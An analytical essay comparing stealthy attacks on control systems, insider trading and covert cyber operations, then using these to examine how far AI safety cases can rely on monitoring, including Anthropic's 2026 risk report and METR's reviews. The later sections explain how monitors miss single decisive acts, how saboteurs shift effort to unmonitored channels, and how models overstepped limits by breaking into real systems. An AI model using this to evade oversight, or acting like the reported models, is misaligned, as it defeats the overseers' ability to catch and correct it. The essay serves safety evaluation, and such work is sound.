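A control system regulates a physical process by measuring and adjusting it. For example, the controller of a heated tank predicts the next temperature reading, compares it with the actual one, and uses the difference, called the innovation, to update its estimate of the tank's state. The standard tool for this is the Kalman filter, which weighs predictions against measurements according to how noisy each is. If the system is linear and its noise is normally distributed, the innovations in an undisturbed system are independent, normally distributed and zero on average. An operator can therefore look for attacks by checking whether the innovations have become too large, lopsided or correlated.

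Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, consider an attacker who can replace the commands sent to the heater but can't tamper with the sensor. The attacker knows the system's equations and the command the controller meant to send, but can't foresee the noise. An attack is strictly stealthy if no detector can do better than guessing. The definition of ε-stealthy covers detectors that keep their chance of missing the attack below some fixed level. An attack is ε-stealthy if none of these detectors can make its false alarm rate fall faster than about e^(−εk), where k is the number of readings. With ε = 0.01, for example, the false alarm rate after 1,000 readings can't be much below one in 22,000. For attacks whose statistical behaviour is steady over time, being ε-stealthy is the same as keeping the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to at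 most ε nats per reading.

The harm is the extra squared error in the controller's predictions. Suppose there is one sensor, the innovations normally have a variance of 1, and the attack raises the variance to α. If the innovations still look like independent normal noise, the KL divergence per reading is ½(α − 1 − log α). Setting this equal to ε gives

α = 1 + 2ε + log α,

and the extra squared error is α − 1. Bai and colleagues prove that no ε-stealthy attack can cause more.

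| Evidence per reading (ε, in nats) | Greatest extra squared error | Readings until the evidence reaches 5 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 50,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 500 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 5 |

Stealth does limit harm of this kind, and a strictly stealthy attacker can do none. But the greatest extra error rises very steeply once an attack is even slightly detectable. It is about 2√ε when ε, the attack's detectability on each reading, is near zero, so making an attack a hundred times harder to detect on each reading reduces the harm only about tenfold.

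The best attack makes the system look slightly noisier. The operator would have more evidence of an attack if the innovations showed a pattern over time or stopped following a normal distribution. The attacker therefore draws random noise and works backwards through the system's equations to find commands that add it to the innovations. This is possible in systems where the right sequence of commands can produce any desired output. The only information the attacker needs from the running system is the command the controller meant to send, so knowing the tank's true state doesn't help. In a system where commands can't produce every output, a simpler attack that the researchers tried came fairly close to the bound.

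An ε-stealthy attack is guaranteed to stay hidden only for a limited time, which is why Khazraei and Pajic criticise this kind of definition. To stay hidden for longer, an attacker has to make the attack weaker, and by the square root law the total extra error can then grow no faster than the square root of the number of readings.

### Why the sensor matters

Strictly stealthy attacks do no harm here because the variance of the innovations equals the variance of the prediction error plus the variance of the sensor's noise. The attacker can't change the sensor's noise, so any loss of accuracy increases the variance of the innovations. The harm therefore depends only on what the operator can see, which is one of the conditions for the general bound from detection theory.

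The result also assumes that no pattern of commands can disturb the system while its effects cancel out at the sensors. Without that assumption, the damage can be much greater. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) simulates seven connected water tanks whose operator measures the level in tank 1 but cares about the level in tank 6. By altering the pump commands, an attacker disturbs tank 6 significantly without setting off the alarm on tank 1. In some systems, commands can grow without limit while their effects nearly cancel at the sensors, so the hidden damage has no maximum. If the controlled system is stable, limiting the attack's total energy also limits the damage.

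An attacker who controls the sensors as well as the heater doesn't need to find such a pattern. Suppose this attacker heats the tank by an extra 20 °C, uses a perfect model to calculate how much this raises each reading, and subtracts that amount before the operator receives it. The operator's record is then exactly what it would have been without the attack. Engineers call this a covert attack. Anand and colleagues explain that an attacker with perfect knowledge can do unlimited damage this way without any detector noticing. (A real tank would eventually boil or burst, but the readings would still look normal.)

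The attacker has to control every sensor that would otherwise reveal the change. *Actuator Security Indices Based on Perfect Undetectability* (2018) calls an attack perfectly undetectable if it leaves no trace in the sensor measurements. Engineers can rate each component by the smallest number of components an attacker must corrupt to tamper with it undetectably. In a standard model of a small power grid, Anand and colleagues report ratings from 2 for the most exposed generator to 6 for the best protected. In the tank, one thermometer that the attacker couldn't alter would reveal the extra heat.

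### How imperfect knowledge restores a limit

Suppose the attacker's model of the tank is 2% wrong. When the attacker adds heat, 2% of the rise in temperature remains in the readings. Suppose also that each reading has a noise of 1 °C and the operator pools 10,000 readings. To keep the total evidence to 0.02 nats, the attacker can leave a shift of only about 0.002 °C in each reading. If we ignore the controller's reaction, this limits the hidden rise in temperature to 0.002/0.02, or 0.1 °C. An attacker whose model was only 0.01% wrong could raise the temperature by 20 °C. The limit is inversely proportional to the error in the attacker's model, so it grows without bound as that error approaches zero.

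A patient attacker can reduce the error. *Detecting Integrity Attacks on Control Systems using a Moving Target Approach* (2017) notes that someone who watches a system's communications long enough can work out its equations. An operator can counter this by changing part of the system before the attacker has time to learn it.

Another defence, which Anand and colleagues call multiplicative watermarking, transforms each reading before sending it and reverses the transformation on arrival. Suppose the sensor multiplies its readings by a secret factor of 1.3 and the controller divides by 1.3. An attacker who heats the tank by 5 °C and subtracts 5 from the transmitted number removes only 3.8 °C from the reading, so the operator sees an unexplained rise of 1.2 °C. A real watermark has to be more complicated, because an attacker could soon discover a single fixed factor.

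An attacker who controls only the sensors and uses false readings to drive an unstable system into danger also needs to know something about the system. Khazraei and Pajic show that in linear systems, the attacker needs to know only how the system changes from one step to the next and how its state determines the readings. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker also needed to know the design of the controller and its filter.

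Good control can make this attack easier to hide. Khazraei and colleagues found that, for nonlinear systems, the guarantee of stealth is stronger when the controller returns the system to its target faster. The false readings describe an imaginary system that the controller is steering successfully, and a better controller makes that system indistinguishable from an undisturbed one sooner. The damage depends on how quickly the real system would diverge from its target without control.

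### How much an insider can earn

Informed traders in financial markets have to hide what they know, because others would change their prices if they could tell who was trading on good information. Albert Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985) gives the standard model of this problem.

In the one-period version, an asset is worth v, normally distributed around the current price p₀ with standard deviation σ_v. An insider knows v and orders x shares. Other people trade for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash, and their combined order is random, with mean zero and standard deviation σ_u. A market maker sees only the total order and sets the price to its best estimate of v given that total. The price therefore rises by λ for each share ordered.

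If the insider buys x shares, the average price is p₀ + λx, so the expected profit is

(v − p₀ − λx) × x.

This is largest at x = (v − p₀)/(2λ). The market maker knows that the insider trades this way. The more of the variation in orders comes from the insider, the more the total reveals about v and the larger λ should be. Only one value of λ is consistent with both the insider's strategy and the market maker's:

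λ = σ_v/(2σ_u), which gives an average profit of σ_v × σ_u/2.

Suppose the price is $100, σ_v is $10 and σ_u is 1,000 shares. Then λ is half a cent per share. An insider who knows the asset is worth $110 buys 1,000 shares at an average price of $105 and makes $5,000. Buying 1,500 shares would raise the price to $107.50 and reduce the profit to $3,750, and buying 2,000 would eliminate it. If the volume of noise trading doubled, the insider could buy twice as many shares at the same price and make $10,000.

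The price, rather than the risk of punishment, limits the insider's trading. The insider also isn't well hidden. Under the insider's best strategy, their orders vary as much as everyone else's combined, which doubles the variance of total orders. The market maker already assumes that an insider is present, and only the direction of the insider's trade is partly hidden.

Kyle's model doesn't include a regulator, but it is easy to add one who knows the normal volume of noise and wants to find out whether anybody is trading on inside information. The insider can trade less to attract less attention. If the market maker expects this, the tradeoff in the example is as follows:

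| Insider's orders, relative to noise | Average profit per auction | Evidence from orders alone (nats) | Evidence if the regulator later learns v (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5,000 | 0.153 | 0.5 |
| 50% | $4,000 | 0.013 | 0.125 |
| 10% | $990 | 0.000025 | 0.005 |

When the regulator sees only the orders, hiding costs an insider trader little profit at first. Giving up a fifth of the profit reduces the evidence by a factor of 11. Hiding costs much more profit when the regulator can compare each order with the value the company later announces, because an insider tends to buy before good news and sell before bad news.

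Over 10,000 independent auctions, an insider who kept the total evidence to 0.02 nats could make about $5.3 million if the regulator saw only the orders, but about $200,000 if the regulator also learned the values. With a hundred times as many auctions, the insider's total profit would grow about 32-fold in the first case and tenfold in the second. The square root law therefore holds here only when the regulator also learns the values.

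An insider gains by trading patiently, even without a regulator. In the continuous version of Kyle's model, the insider spreads the trades out, so the price reflects the information gradually. The insider's average profit is twice that in the one-period model with the same total amount of noise.

### The subversive trilemma

For covert operations there is no comparable formula, only a theory and a small number of cases. Maschmeyer (2021), in *The Subversive Trilemma*, defines subversion as secretly exploiting weaknesses in a system to turn it against its owner. He argues that spies and hackers who do this face a tradeoff between three things:

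- speed, the time from starting an operation to producing an effect;
- intensity, which combines how severe the effect is with how many targets it reaches;
- control over the target system and over what happens to it.

Improving one tends to worsen the other two. An attacker in a hurry has less time to study the target and makes more mistakes. An attacker who breaks into more systems gives more people a chance to notice. If each infected computer had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing an operation, an attack on 100 computers would stay secret about 90% of the time, while an attack on 10,000 would almost always be exposed. Being careful takes time. Stuxnet, the computer virus that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, took about five years to develop, but an antivirus company in Belarus discovered it after it spread too far.

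Maschmeyer tests the theory on five cyberattacks against Ukraine that investigators attribute to Russian-sponsored hackers. He chose this conflict because the attackers were skilled, knew the country well and had years to practise, so the constraints should have been weaker than usual.

| Target or name | Preparation | Effect | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Computers down for up to 20 hours | Staff restored backups before the vote |
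| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people lost power for up to six hours | Engineers switched to manual operation |
| Kyiv power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Power cut for 75 minutes | An addressing error prevented lasting damage |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | About 500,000 computers disabled in Ukraine | Spread to 65 countries, including Russia |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Brief disruption at about 200 targets | No uncontrolled spread |

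Only NotPetya had a measurable strategic effect, reducing Ukraine's economic output by about 0.5% that year. It also damaged a Russian state oil company and led to American sanctions. The comparison with BadRabbit is the best evidence for the trilemma, because the same group carried out both attacks with largely the same code. The hackers spent twice as long on BadRabbit and stopped it from spreading automatically, and it did far less harm. But 65% of its victims were in Russia, which would be surprising if Russia had carefully controlled the attack.

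The other cases fit less neatly. The 2016 grid attack took a year longer to prepare than the 2015 one but caused a shorter power cut. Maschmeyer counts the 2016 attack as more intense because it could have caused lasting damage. The defenders had also learned from the first attack, so the two attacks didn't face equally prepared defenders. Loss of "control" can mean early discovery, failure to produce an effect, quick recovery or collateral damage, so almost any disappointing result qualifies. The power companies had noticed the 2015 intruders months before the attack and done nothing, so it succeeded through luck more than stealth.

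### Objections to the trilemma

Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objects that ordinary military operations also must balance speed, intensity and control. Commanders of American bombers over Germany in the Second World War faced the same choices without hiding their attacks. If he is right, the three-way tradeoff isn't evidence that secrecy reduces effectiveness. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replies that a bomb is just as destructive when the enemy knows it is coming, whereas a hacker usually loses access once the victim discovers the intrusion.

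Healey also wants to add secrecy as a fourth variable, since attackers choose how much of it they need. Maschmeyer treats secrecy as a threshold that every operation has to meet until it produces its effect. Healey's version is closer to a harm-detection frontier, which requires secrecy to vary. But neither measures secrecy, so the five cases can't show how much more harm an attacker could do by accepting a greater risk of discovery.

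Healey's strongest counterexample is an attack that reaches many victims through one weakness. The Russian hackers who compromised the software company SolarWinds put great effort into secrecy, yet they gained access to 18,000 organisations and exploited more than a hundred of them. Maschmeyer answers that this was espionage, and that his theory covers only operations that disrupt or damage their targets. This restriction narrows the theory considerably, because stealing secrets is also harmful and doesn't require the thief to do anything conspicuous afterwards.

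The way organisations work may also explain some of the effectiveness lost to secrecy. An article in War on the Rocks argues that US Cyber Command is slow because it inherited the patient habits of an intelligence agency, not because the technology requires it. Healey adds that five separate attacks are little evidence of the cumulative effect of a long campaign, and that AI may help attackers more than defenders. Maschmeyer expects new technology to change the balance between the three variables without removing the tradeoff. Both wrote in 2022, before AI agents could carry out difficult intrusions themselves. Maschmeyer's 2024 book, which Ewbank (2025) reviews, extends the argument to Cold War covert operations.

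### Noise, knowledge and observation

In all three fields, the adversary needs noise to hide in. In the tank, doubling the variance of the innovations doubles the extra squared error an attacker can cause at the same ε. Kyle's insider earns twice as much when the volume of other trading doubles. A spy can disguise sabotage as an accident only if accidents sometimes happen at the factory.

The adversary also has to understand the system. If Kyle's insider thought the noise was 2,000 shares when it was 1,000, the insider would order twice the optimal number of shares and make no profit on average. The hackers who attacked Kyiv's grid spent 31 months preparing, but didn't know that its equipment reversed the order of network addresses.

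What the observer can see may matter most. An attacker who controls only the heater in a heated tank can't make the controller's predictions less accurate without leaving evidence. If the same attacker also controls the sensor and has a perfect model of the tank, they can do any amount of damage without leaving a trace in the readings, even though the tank and its noise haven't changed.

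## How much can a safety case rest on monitoring?

If hiding subversion always made it less effective, a developer whose monitors have found nothing alarming could argue that its models are safe to use, because any harmful course of action would be either large enough for the overseer to catch or small enough to tolerate.

The argument can be written as a bound on expected harm. Let T be the most harm the developer will accept and B the worst harm the system could do. Suppose that if a course of action would do more harm than T, overseers have a probability of at least r of stopping it before it does damage. The expected harm from any course of action is then at most the larger of T and (1 − r) × B. If T is 10, B is 1,000 and r is 99%, the bound is 10. If B is a million, the bound is 10,000, and r would have to reach 99.999% to bring it back to 10.

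A developer who claims a high r is relying on four premises:

- Monitoring covers every route by which the model could do more than T.
- The tests behind the estimate used saboteurs who tried as hard as a real one would.
- When a monitor raises an alarm, somebody responds in time.
- The results still hold for the next model.

### Long plans and single acts

The argument works best against plans with many steps. If each step independently has a probability p of alerting the overseer, a plan of n steps escapes notice with probability (1 − p)ⁿ:

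| Chance of detection at each step | 1 step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% escape | 12% | 0.003% |
| 5% | 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 99% | 82% | 37% |

A monitor that misses 90% of individual actions would still catch most 20-step plans, but it would catch only 10% of single decisive acts. Anthropic (2025) drew a similar distinction in its pilot report, which gives strong reassurance about harms that require a model to act reliably and evade detection over a long period, but less about harms that could result from one-off actions.

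This protection can disappear quickly. If a new model is one-tenth as likely to be caught at each step, its chance of getting away with a single act rises only from 90% to 99%, but its chance of completing a 20-step plan undetected rises from 12% to 82%.

The steps also have to be independent. Imagine that a monitor has a 20% chance of noticing each step of half of all plans, and no chance of noticing any step of the other half. Its average detection rate is still 10% per step, but 51% of 20-step plans escape, and at least 50% would escape however long the plans were. A developer who measured only the average would expect 12% of the 20-step plans to escape.

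In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, the Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) analyse the extreme case of an irreversible act that takes no time, so the overseer learns of it only after it has happened. If such acts occur at an average rate Λ, the probability of at least one within a time t is 1 − e^(−Λt), however good the monitoring. At a rate of one per century, the probability over five years is 4.9%. The only way to lower this probability is to reduce Λ beforehand by taking away the agent's ability to perform the act.

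This result follows almost directly from its main assumption that monitoring can't affect how often the act occurs. Many catastrophic acts require preparation that a monitor could notice, and the arithmetic for longer plans applies to those acts. A safety case therefore has to establish how many visible steps come before each act that would be disastrous.

### What 300 clean tests can establish

Suppose a developer runs 300 sabotage tests and the model never succeeds. If the model's true success rate were p, the chance of 300 failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so a success rate above 1% is unlikely. In general, if the model fails all n tests, the developer can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a success.

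Even a 1% limit can be too high. If a model tried sabotage in each of 100,000 tasks, that limit would be consistent with 1,000 successes.

The limit also applies only to the mixture of attempts that the developer tested. If the 300 tests consisted of ten methods of sabotage tried 30 times each, the success rate of any one method could be as high as 9.5%. A saboteur that knew which method was best would use it every time, so the relevant limit would be 9.5%. The tests give no limit for an untested method.

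Testers can make their tests more like a strong attempt to evade the monitor by giving the model time to find its own methods, training it for the task, and telling it how the monitor works. Running more of the same tests without these changes won't help. Even with them, testers can't guarantee that a model that recognises the test is really trying.

### Anthropic's argument in August 2026

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is one of the most detailed attempts to make an argument of this kind. It covers the period to 15 July and deals mainly with Mythos 5 and a more capable internal model that the company calls Model 2. The concern is that a misaligned model with access to an organisation's systems could tamper with them, or with its decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic considers eight pathways:

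- doing safety research slightly badly across the board;
- sabotaging particular pieces of safety research;
- planting backdoors in code for future models to use;
- poisoning the training data of future models;
- copying itself out of the company and operating on its own;
- running inside the company without authorisation;
- undermining research at other AI developers;
- undermining decisions in major governments.

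Anthropic argues separately about three kinds of misalignment. Pervasive misalignment appears across a wide range of situations, while context-dependent misalignment appears only in some.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgement of the danger | Chance of preventing a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
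| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Much of the argument depends on the further claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic uses this term for the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight the company uses to evaluate and restrain them. If models can't do this, misaligned ones should have left evidence, so a lack of evidence is a good sign.

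A clean monitoring record can be strong evidence against hidden misalignment or almost none, depending on how well the model could hide it. Suppose an overseer initially gives a new model a 10% chance of severe hidden misalignment, then monitors it for a long time and finds none. If monitoring had a 95% chance of exposing the misalignment, the overseer's estimate should fall to about 0.6%. If monitoring had a 50% chance, the estimate should fall only to 5.3%, and with a 10% chance, to 9.1%.

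Anthropic relies on this claim in several places. It argues that earlier models showed no severe pervasive misalignment, that its assessment of the current models found none, and that monitoring would probably catch a model that began to cause serious harm. All three arguments would be weaker if models could hide well. If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time and are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. But if there is a 5% chance that the company has underestimated its models' ability to hide, and all three safeguards would then fail together, the chance that all three fail rises to just over 5%.

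Some of the supporting evidence comes from models that Anthropic deliberately trained to misbehave pervasively. Their misbehaviour was easy to notice, which suggests that pervasive misalignment wouldn't be subtle if it arose by accident. This is reasonable evidence about accidents in similar training, but weaker evidence about a model with some reason to conceal its aims, unless the deliberate training also rewarded concealment.

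For reversible harms from models used inside the company, other than generally poor safety research, Anthropic gives a chain of four steps:

1. A model that wanted to cause harm would probably try many times.
2. Many of these attempts would happen where monitors are looking.
3. The monitors would probably detect at least one.
4. Once Anthropic had detected one, it would probably be able to limit the harm.

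Under favourable assumptions, even a mediocre monitor is likely to catch at least one of many attempts at subversion. If half the attempts happen in monitored places, and monitors catch 30% of those, each attempt has a 15% chance of detection. After 20 attempts, the chance that the monitors have caught at least one is 96%.

But an average of nearly six attempts would go unnoticed before the first detection. The argument therefore works only if those early attempts do little damage, or damage that people can repair, which is why Anthropic restricts it to reversible harms. The model must also keep trying without carefully choosing where. If it made every attempt where there was no monitoring, the chance of detection would be zero however many attempts it made.

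Anthropic handles irreversible harms separately. The likely routes are a model copying itself outside the company or running without authorisation inside it. Anthropic again judges that it would probably be able to intervene. Some of its defences block actions instead of reporting them, such as security around the model's weights, isolated test environments, review of code changes, and classifiers that stop some actions. For irreversible harms, a safety case has to rest on these blocking measures or on monitors that catch a model preparing to cause them.

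Anthropic also separately addresses safety research that is slightly bad across the board. It accepts that this is difficult to detect, but argues that people might still catch it and that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. This argument is where the company relies most directly on a tradeoff between covertness and effectiveness.

Anthropic names several ways its assessment could be wrong. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, or recognise tests more often. Their capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. Some forms of context-dependent misalignment might also be more harmful and harder to find than it expects. Either of the first two would directly undermine the inference from a clean record, and a sudden change would make results from existing models a poor guide to the next one.

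### METR's reviews

In 2025, Anthropic described the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as "very low but not negligible". METR agreed that the risk was low but noted that the tests might have missed some kinds of misaligned reasoning. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its broader estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

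In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this newer argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

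That is a serious criticism even though METR accepted the conclusion. If the methods would produce the same answer whether the risk was low or moderate, a reader learns very little from it. And if safety depends on what models can't yet do, it has to be established again for each more capable model.

After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside readers can't check this, and they would overrate the monitoring from the public evidence alone.

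METR's review was fairly light. METR relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and didn't test the monitors itself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR didn't change any of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, was a pilot assessment of the risk of rogue deployment, in which AI agents run inside a company without its permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Working with several companies lets an assessor see whether a weakness is unique to one of them. But the assessment covered only four weeks, and companies' agents and safeguards change quickly.

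METR's conclusion also depends on capability limits that are changing. In a June progress report, METR (2026) noted that AI agents can recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code, work that would take people weeks. Skill at long programming tasks isn't the same as skill at hiding, but a model that makes fewer mistakes during a long task can also carry out longer plans.

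### Harm that nobody tried to hide

The incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate involved little concealment. Models taking cybersecurity tests broke into real computer systems, and the company took about three months to notice the earliest case in its first disclosure. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a fourth incident from January 2026, which the company found only in August.

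The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts where it thought this could have happened. The agent missed some transcripts that contained evidence of internet access, and Anthropic found them later while collecting material for METR.

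It then ran a much wider search, scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents, with no others as severe.

This shows that monitoring can work well when someone runs it on the right material, but four known cases are too few to measure how well. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four. Harm that a model had deliberately disguised might also be much harder to find than these were.

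The rate of four incidents in 481 million transcripts is also easy to misread, because models may have had no opportunity to do anything similar in the vast majority of those transcripts. When the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a test, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). These figures count different kinds of event, but they show why a low average over all use is weak evidence of what a model will do when it has both a reason and an opportunity to misbehave.

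Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two problems with the company's models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. None of these requires a model to have hidden aims or any skill at hiding, so evidence that models lack covert capabilities would not have ruled the incidents out.

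METR plots incidents on separate scales for overreach, which is how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and deceptiveness. An agent that breaks into a company's server and records each step in its log would rank high for overreach and low for deceptiveness. It would do as much damage as a deceptive agent if nobody read the log.

Gaps in monitoring coverage can be large. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's content screening affected 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That screening guards against misuse by people rather than sabotage by models, but monitoring for sabotage can also have gaps. As thezvi points out, part of Anthropic's August report concerns unmonitored agents that had access to sensitive resources.

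A developer therefore needs separate evidence that its monitors cover what it thinks they cover. For example, it can insert harmless test cases at random throughout its systems and count how many reach a monitor. If all 300 out of 300 arrive, the monitors probably miss less than 1% of the places where a test could have been inserted. But this can't reveal a gap in a system that nobody knew to include.

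### Detecting harm in time

Three or seven months is too long for most kinds of harm. Nagaraj and Lee state the general requirement that detecting a problem and reacting to it must together take less time than the problem takes to get out of control.

They calculate the average detection delay as

delay = Δ × (½ + log(1/α)/K),

where Δ is the time between looks at the system, α is the tolerated level of false alarms, and K is the evidence gained from each look, measured as a KL divergence. The one-half appears because trouble starts, on average, halfway between two looks. The rest is the number of looks needed to collect enough evidence.

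In their example, an AI agent trading in a financial market begins to take on too much debt and will break its limit in 20 seconds. Each look gives 0.2 nats of evidence, and α is 0.001, so an alarm takes about 35 looks. If the monitor looks every tenth of a second, it raises the alarm after 3.5 seconds, leaving plenty of time to restrain the agent. If it looks every 30 seconds, the alarm takes more than 17 minutes, which is too late to prevent the breach even though the monitor is just as accurate.

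In many sabotage tests, the monitor reads a complete transcript after the agent has finished. A good score on such a test is evidence that somebody could have found the harm afterwards, but it doesn't show whether the monitor is fast enough to prevent it. A safety case that covers irreversible harm also needs to report how long the monitor takes to detect harmful actions.

Human response adds to the delay. If a company produced 10 million transcripts a day and an automated monitor flagged only 0.1% of them, staff would have 10,000 flags to investigate daily. At ten minutes each, that would take more than 200 people working eight-hour days. A company that couldn't spare them would have to automate part of the investigation, accept a backlog or raise the threshold for flagging, and each of these affects the chance of stopping harm in time.

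### Where the saboteur goes instead

In the arithmetic so far, the saboteur's choices are fixed. In an inspection game, the overseer and the saboteur each choose a strategy in response to the other. Game theorists began studying these games in the 1960s for arms control.

Suppose an AI agent can sabotage one report each week. The agent gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 9 if it is caught. The overseer loses 1 by inspecting a report and 50 by missing sabotage. The agent would always sabotage if the overseer never inspected, but inspecting every report would deter all sabotage and make the inspections a waste of effort. Neither situation is stable, so in equilibrium both sides randomize.

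If the overseer inspects with probability q, sabotage gains the agent nothing on average when

(1 − q) × 1 = q × 9,

which gives q = 10%. The overseer is indifferent about inspecting when the expected loss from missed sabotage equals the cost of an inspection. This happens when the agent sabotages 2% of reports, since 0.02 × 50 = 1.

Raising the agent's penalty from 9 to 99 lets the overseer save money on inspections but does not reduce sabotage. The overseer now inspects only 1% of reports, because that is enough to make sabotage unprofitable on average, and the agent still sabotages 2%. With fewer inspections, the share of reports with undetected sabotage rises slightly, from 1.8% to 1.98%.

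An overseer who can commit to a policy does much better. If the agent knows that the overseer will inspect 11% of reports whatever happens, it loses on average by sabotaging and has no reason to try. A developer can commit to this by automating random inspections and not reducing them after a quiet period.

The problem is harder when the attacker has more than one way to do harm. Nagaraj and Lee prove a "detection deflection theorem" about an attacker who divides a fixed amount of effort between a channel that the defender monitors and one that no monitor can see. Each channel has diminishing returns, so the attacker uses both. Better monitoring lowers the return from the monitored channel, so the attacker moves effort to the unmonitored one.

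If both channels start out equally rewarding and quadrupling the effort in one of them doubles the harm, their formulas give these results:

| Spending on detection | Effort in unmonitored channel | Harm through monitored channel | Harm through unmonitored channel | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.94 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

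Incidents in the monitored channel almost disappear, but harm in the unmonitored channel rises by 40%, and total harm falls by less than a third. An overseer who counted only incidents in the monitored channel would think that monitoring had removed nearly all the harm.

Monitoring still helps in this example, because the total falls. It becomes counterproductive only if harm in the unmonitored channel is much worse. If each unit there counts ten times as much, perhaps because it is irreversible, the total increases from 7.8 to 9.9 as spending rises from 0 to 2. Nagaraj and Lee are mainly concerned with cases like this, since they identify the unmonitored channel with irreversible financial disasters.

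The theorem also depends on the attacker having a fixed total amount of effort. If the attacker could instead use any amount, at a constant penalty per unit, it would choose its effort on each channel separately. Better monitoring of one channel would then reduce effort there without changing effort on the other. Deflection is most likely when a scarce resource, such as a limited number of actions, forces the attacker to choose between channels.

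Nagaraj and Lee cite no experiment that measures this effect in AI models, and their numbers are illustrative. But training can produce something similar without strategic calculation, as when Anwar and colleagues' models learned to mislead the monitor that judged their reasoning.

Nagaraj and Lee also consider how to divide a fixed budget between detection and prevention, meaning steps that remove the attacker's ability to do the worst harm. In their model, the defender should spend nothing on detection once the attacker's capability passes a threshold. But each extra unit of budget raises that threshold by a factor of about 7.4, so a well-funded defender should usually do both. The model also treats detection and prevention as entirely separate, whereas in practice an overseer often learns what to prevent by detecting earlier attempts.

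### Layers, later audits and deterrence

Defenders can reply that developers don't have to rely on a single monitor. If five independent checks each miss 20% of attacks, only about one attack in 3,000 gets past all five. This argument is persuasive when the checks are in fact independent.

Monitors built from the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If each monitor's score contains random error with variance σ², and the errors of any two monitors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average score from N monitors is

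σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

When ρ is 0.3, five monitors are equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to only 3.3. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend adding monitors that examine different information.

Layers of different kinds are better still. A monitor, a limit on the agent's permissions and a person who must approve major changes can all fail, but they are less likely to fail for the same reason. The permission limit also works even when nothing looks suspicious.

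A second reply is that later audits can catch what monitoring missed. If a transcript escapes today's monitor, an overseer can check it again next year with a better one. Anthropic's discovery in August of an incident from January shows that this can work. An overseer can also combine evidence from many old records that was too weak to notice in any one of them. This makes audits particularly useful against slow sabotage of safety research, provided that researchers can still correct the results.

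Audits can also test the monitor itself. If people carefully read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts that the monitor had passed and found no harm, the true rate of harm among such transcripts would probably be below 0.1%. But 0.1% of 481 million transcripts is 481,000, so a random audit that can reveal frequent failures is still poor at ruling out a few disastrous ones. If the harm can't be undone, finding it later in an audit only prevents a repetition.

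Deterrence is the third reply. A model that expects an overseer to catch it eventually may decide not to attempt sabotage. If the model gains G by succeeding and loses L by getting caught, sabotage has a negative expected value when the chance of getting caught exceeds G/(G + L). This threshold is 50% when G and L are equal, and 99% when G is 99 times L.

Deterrence is therefore weakest against a single decisive act, which is also the hardest kind for a monitor to catch. Deterrence also depends on the model's goals, since a model that expects its developer to replace it soon anyway may have little to lose from being caught.

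Prevention can also deter attacks. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, removing part of an attacker's access reduces both the chance that an attempt succeeds and the effort the attacker thinks worthwhile. If half the access is removed, each effect halves the rate of catastrophes, so together they cut it to a quarter. The deterrent effect exists only if the attacker weighs its prospects. A model that has convinced itself it is in a simulation, as one did in the 2026 incidents, isn't doing that, so removing half its access would only halve the rate.
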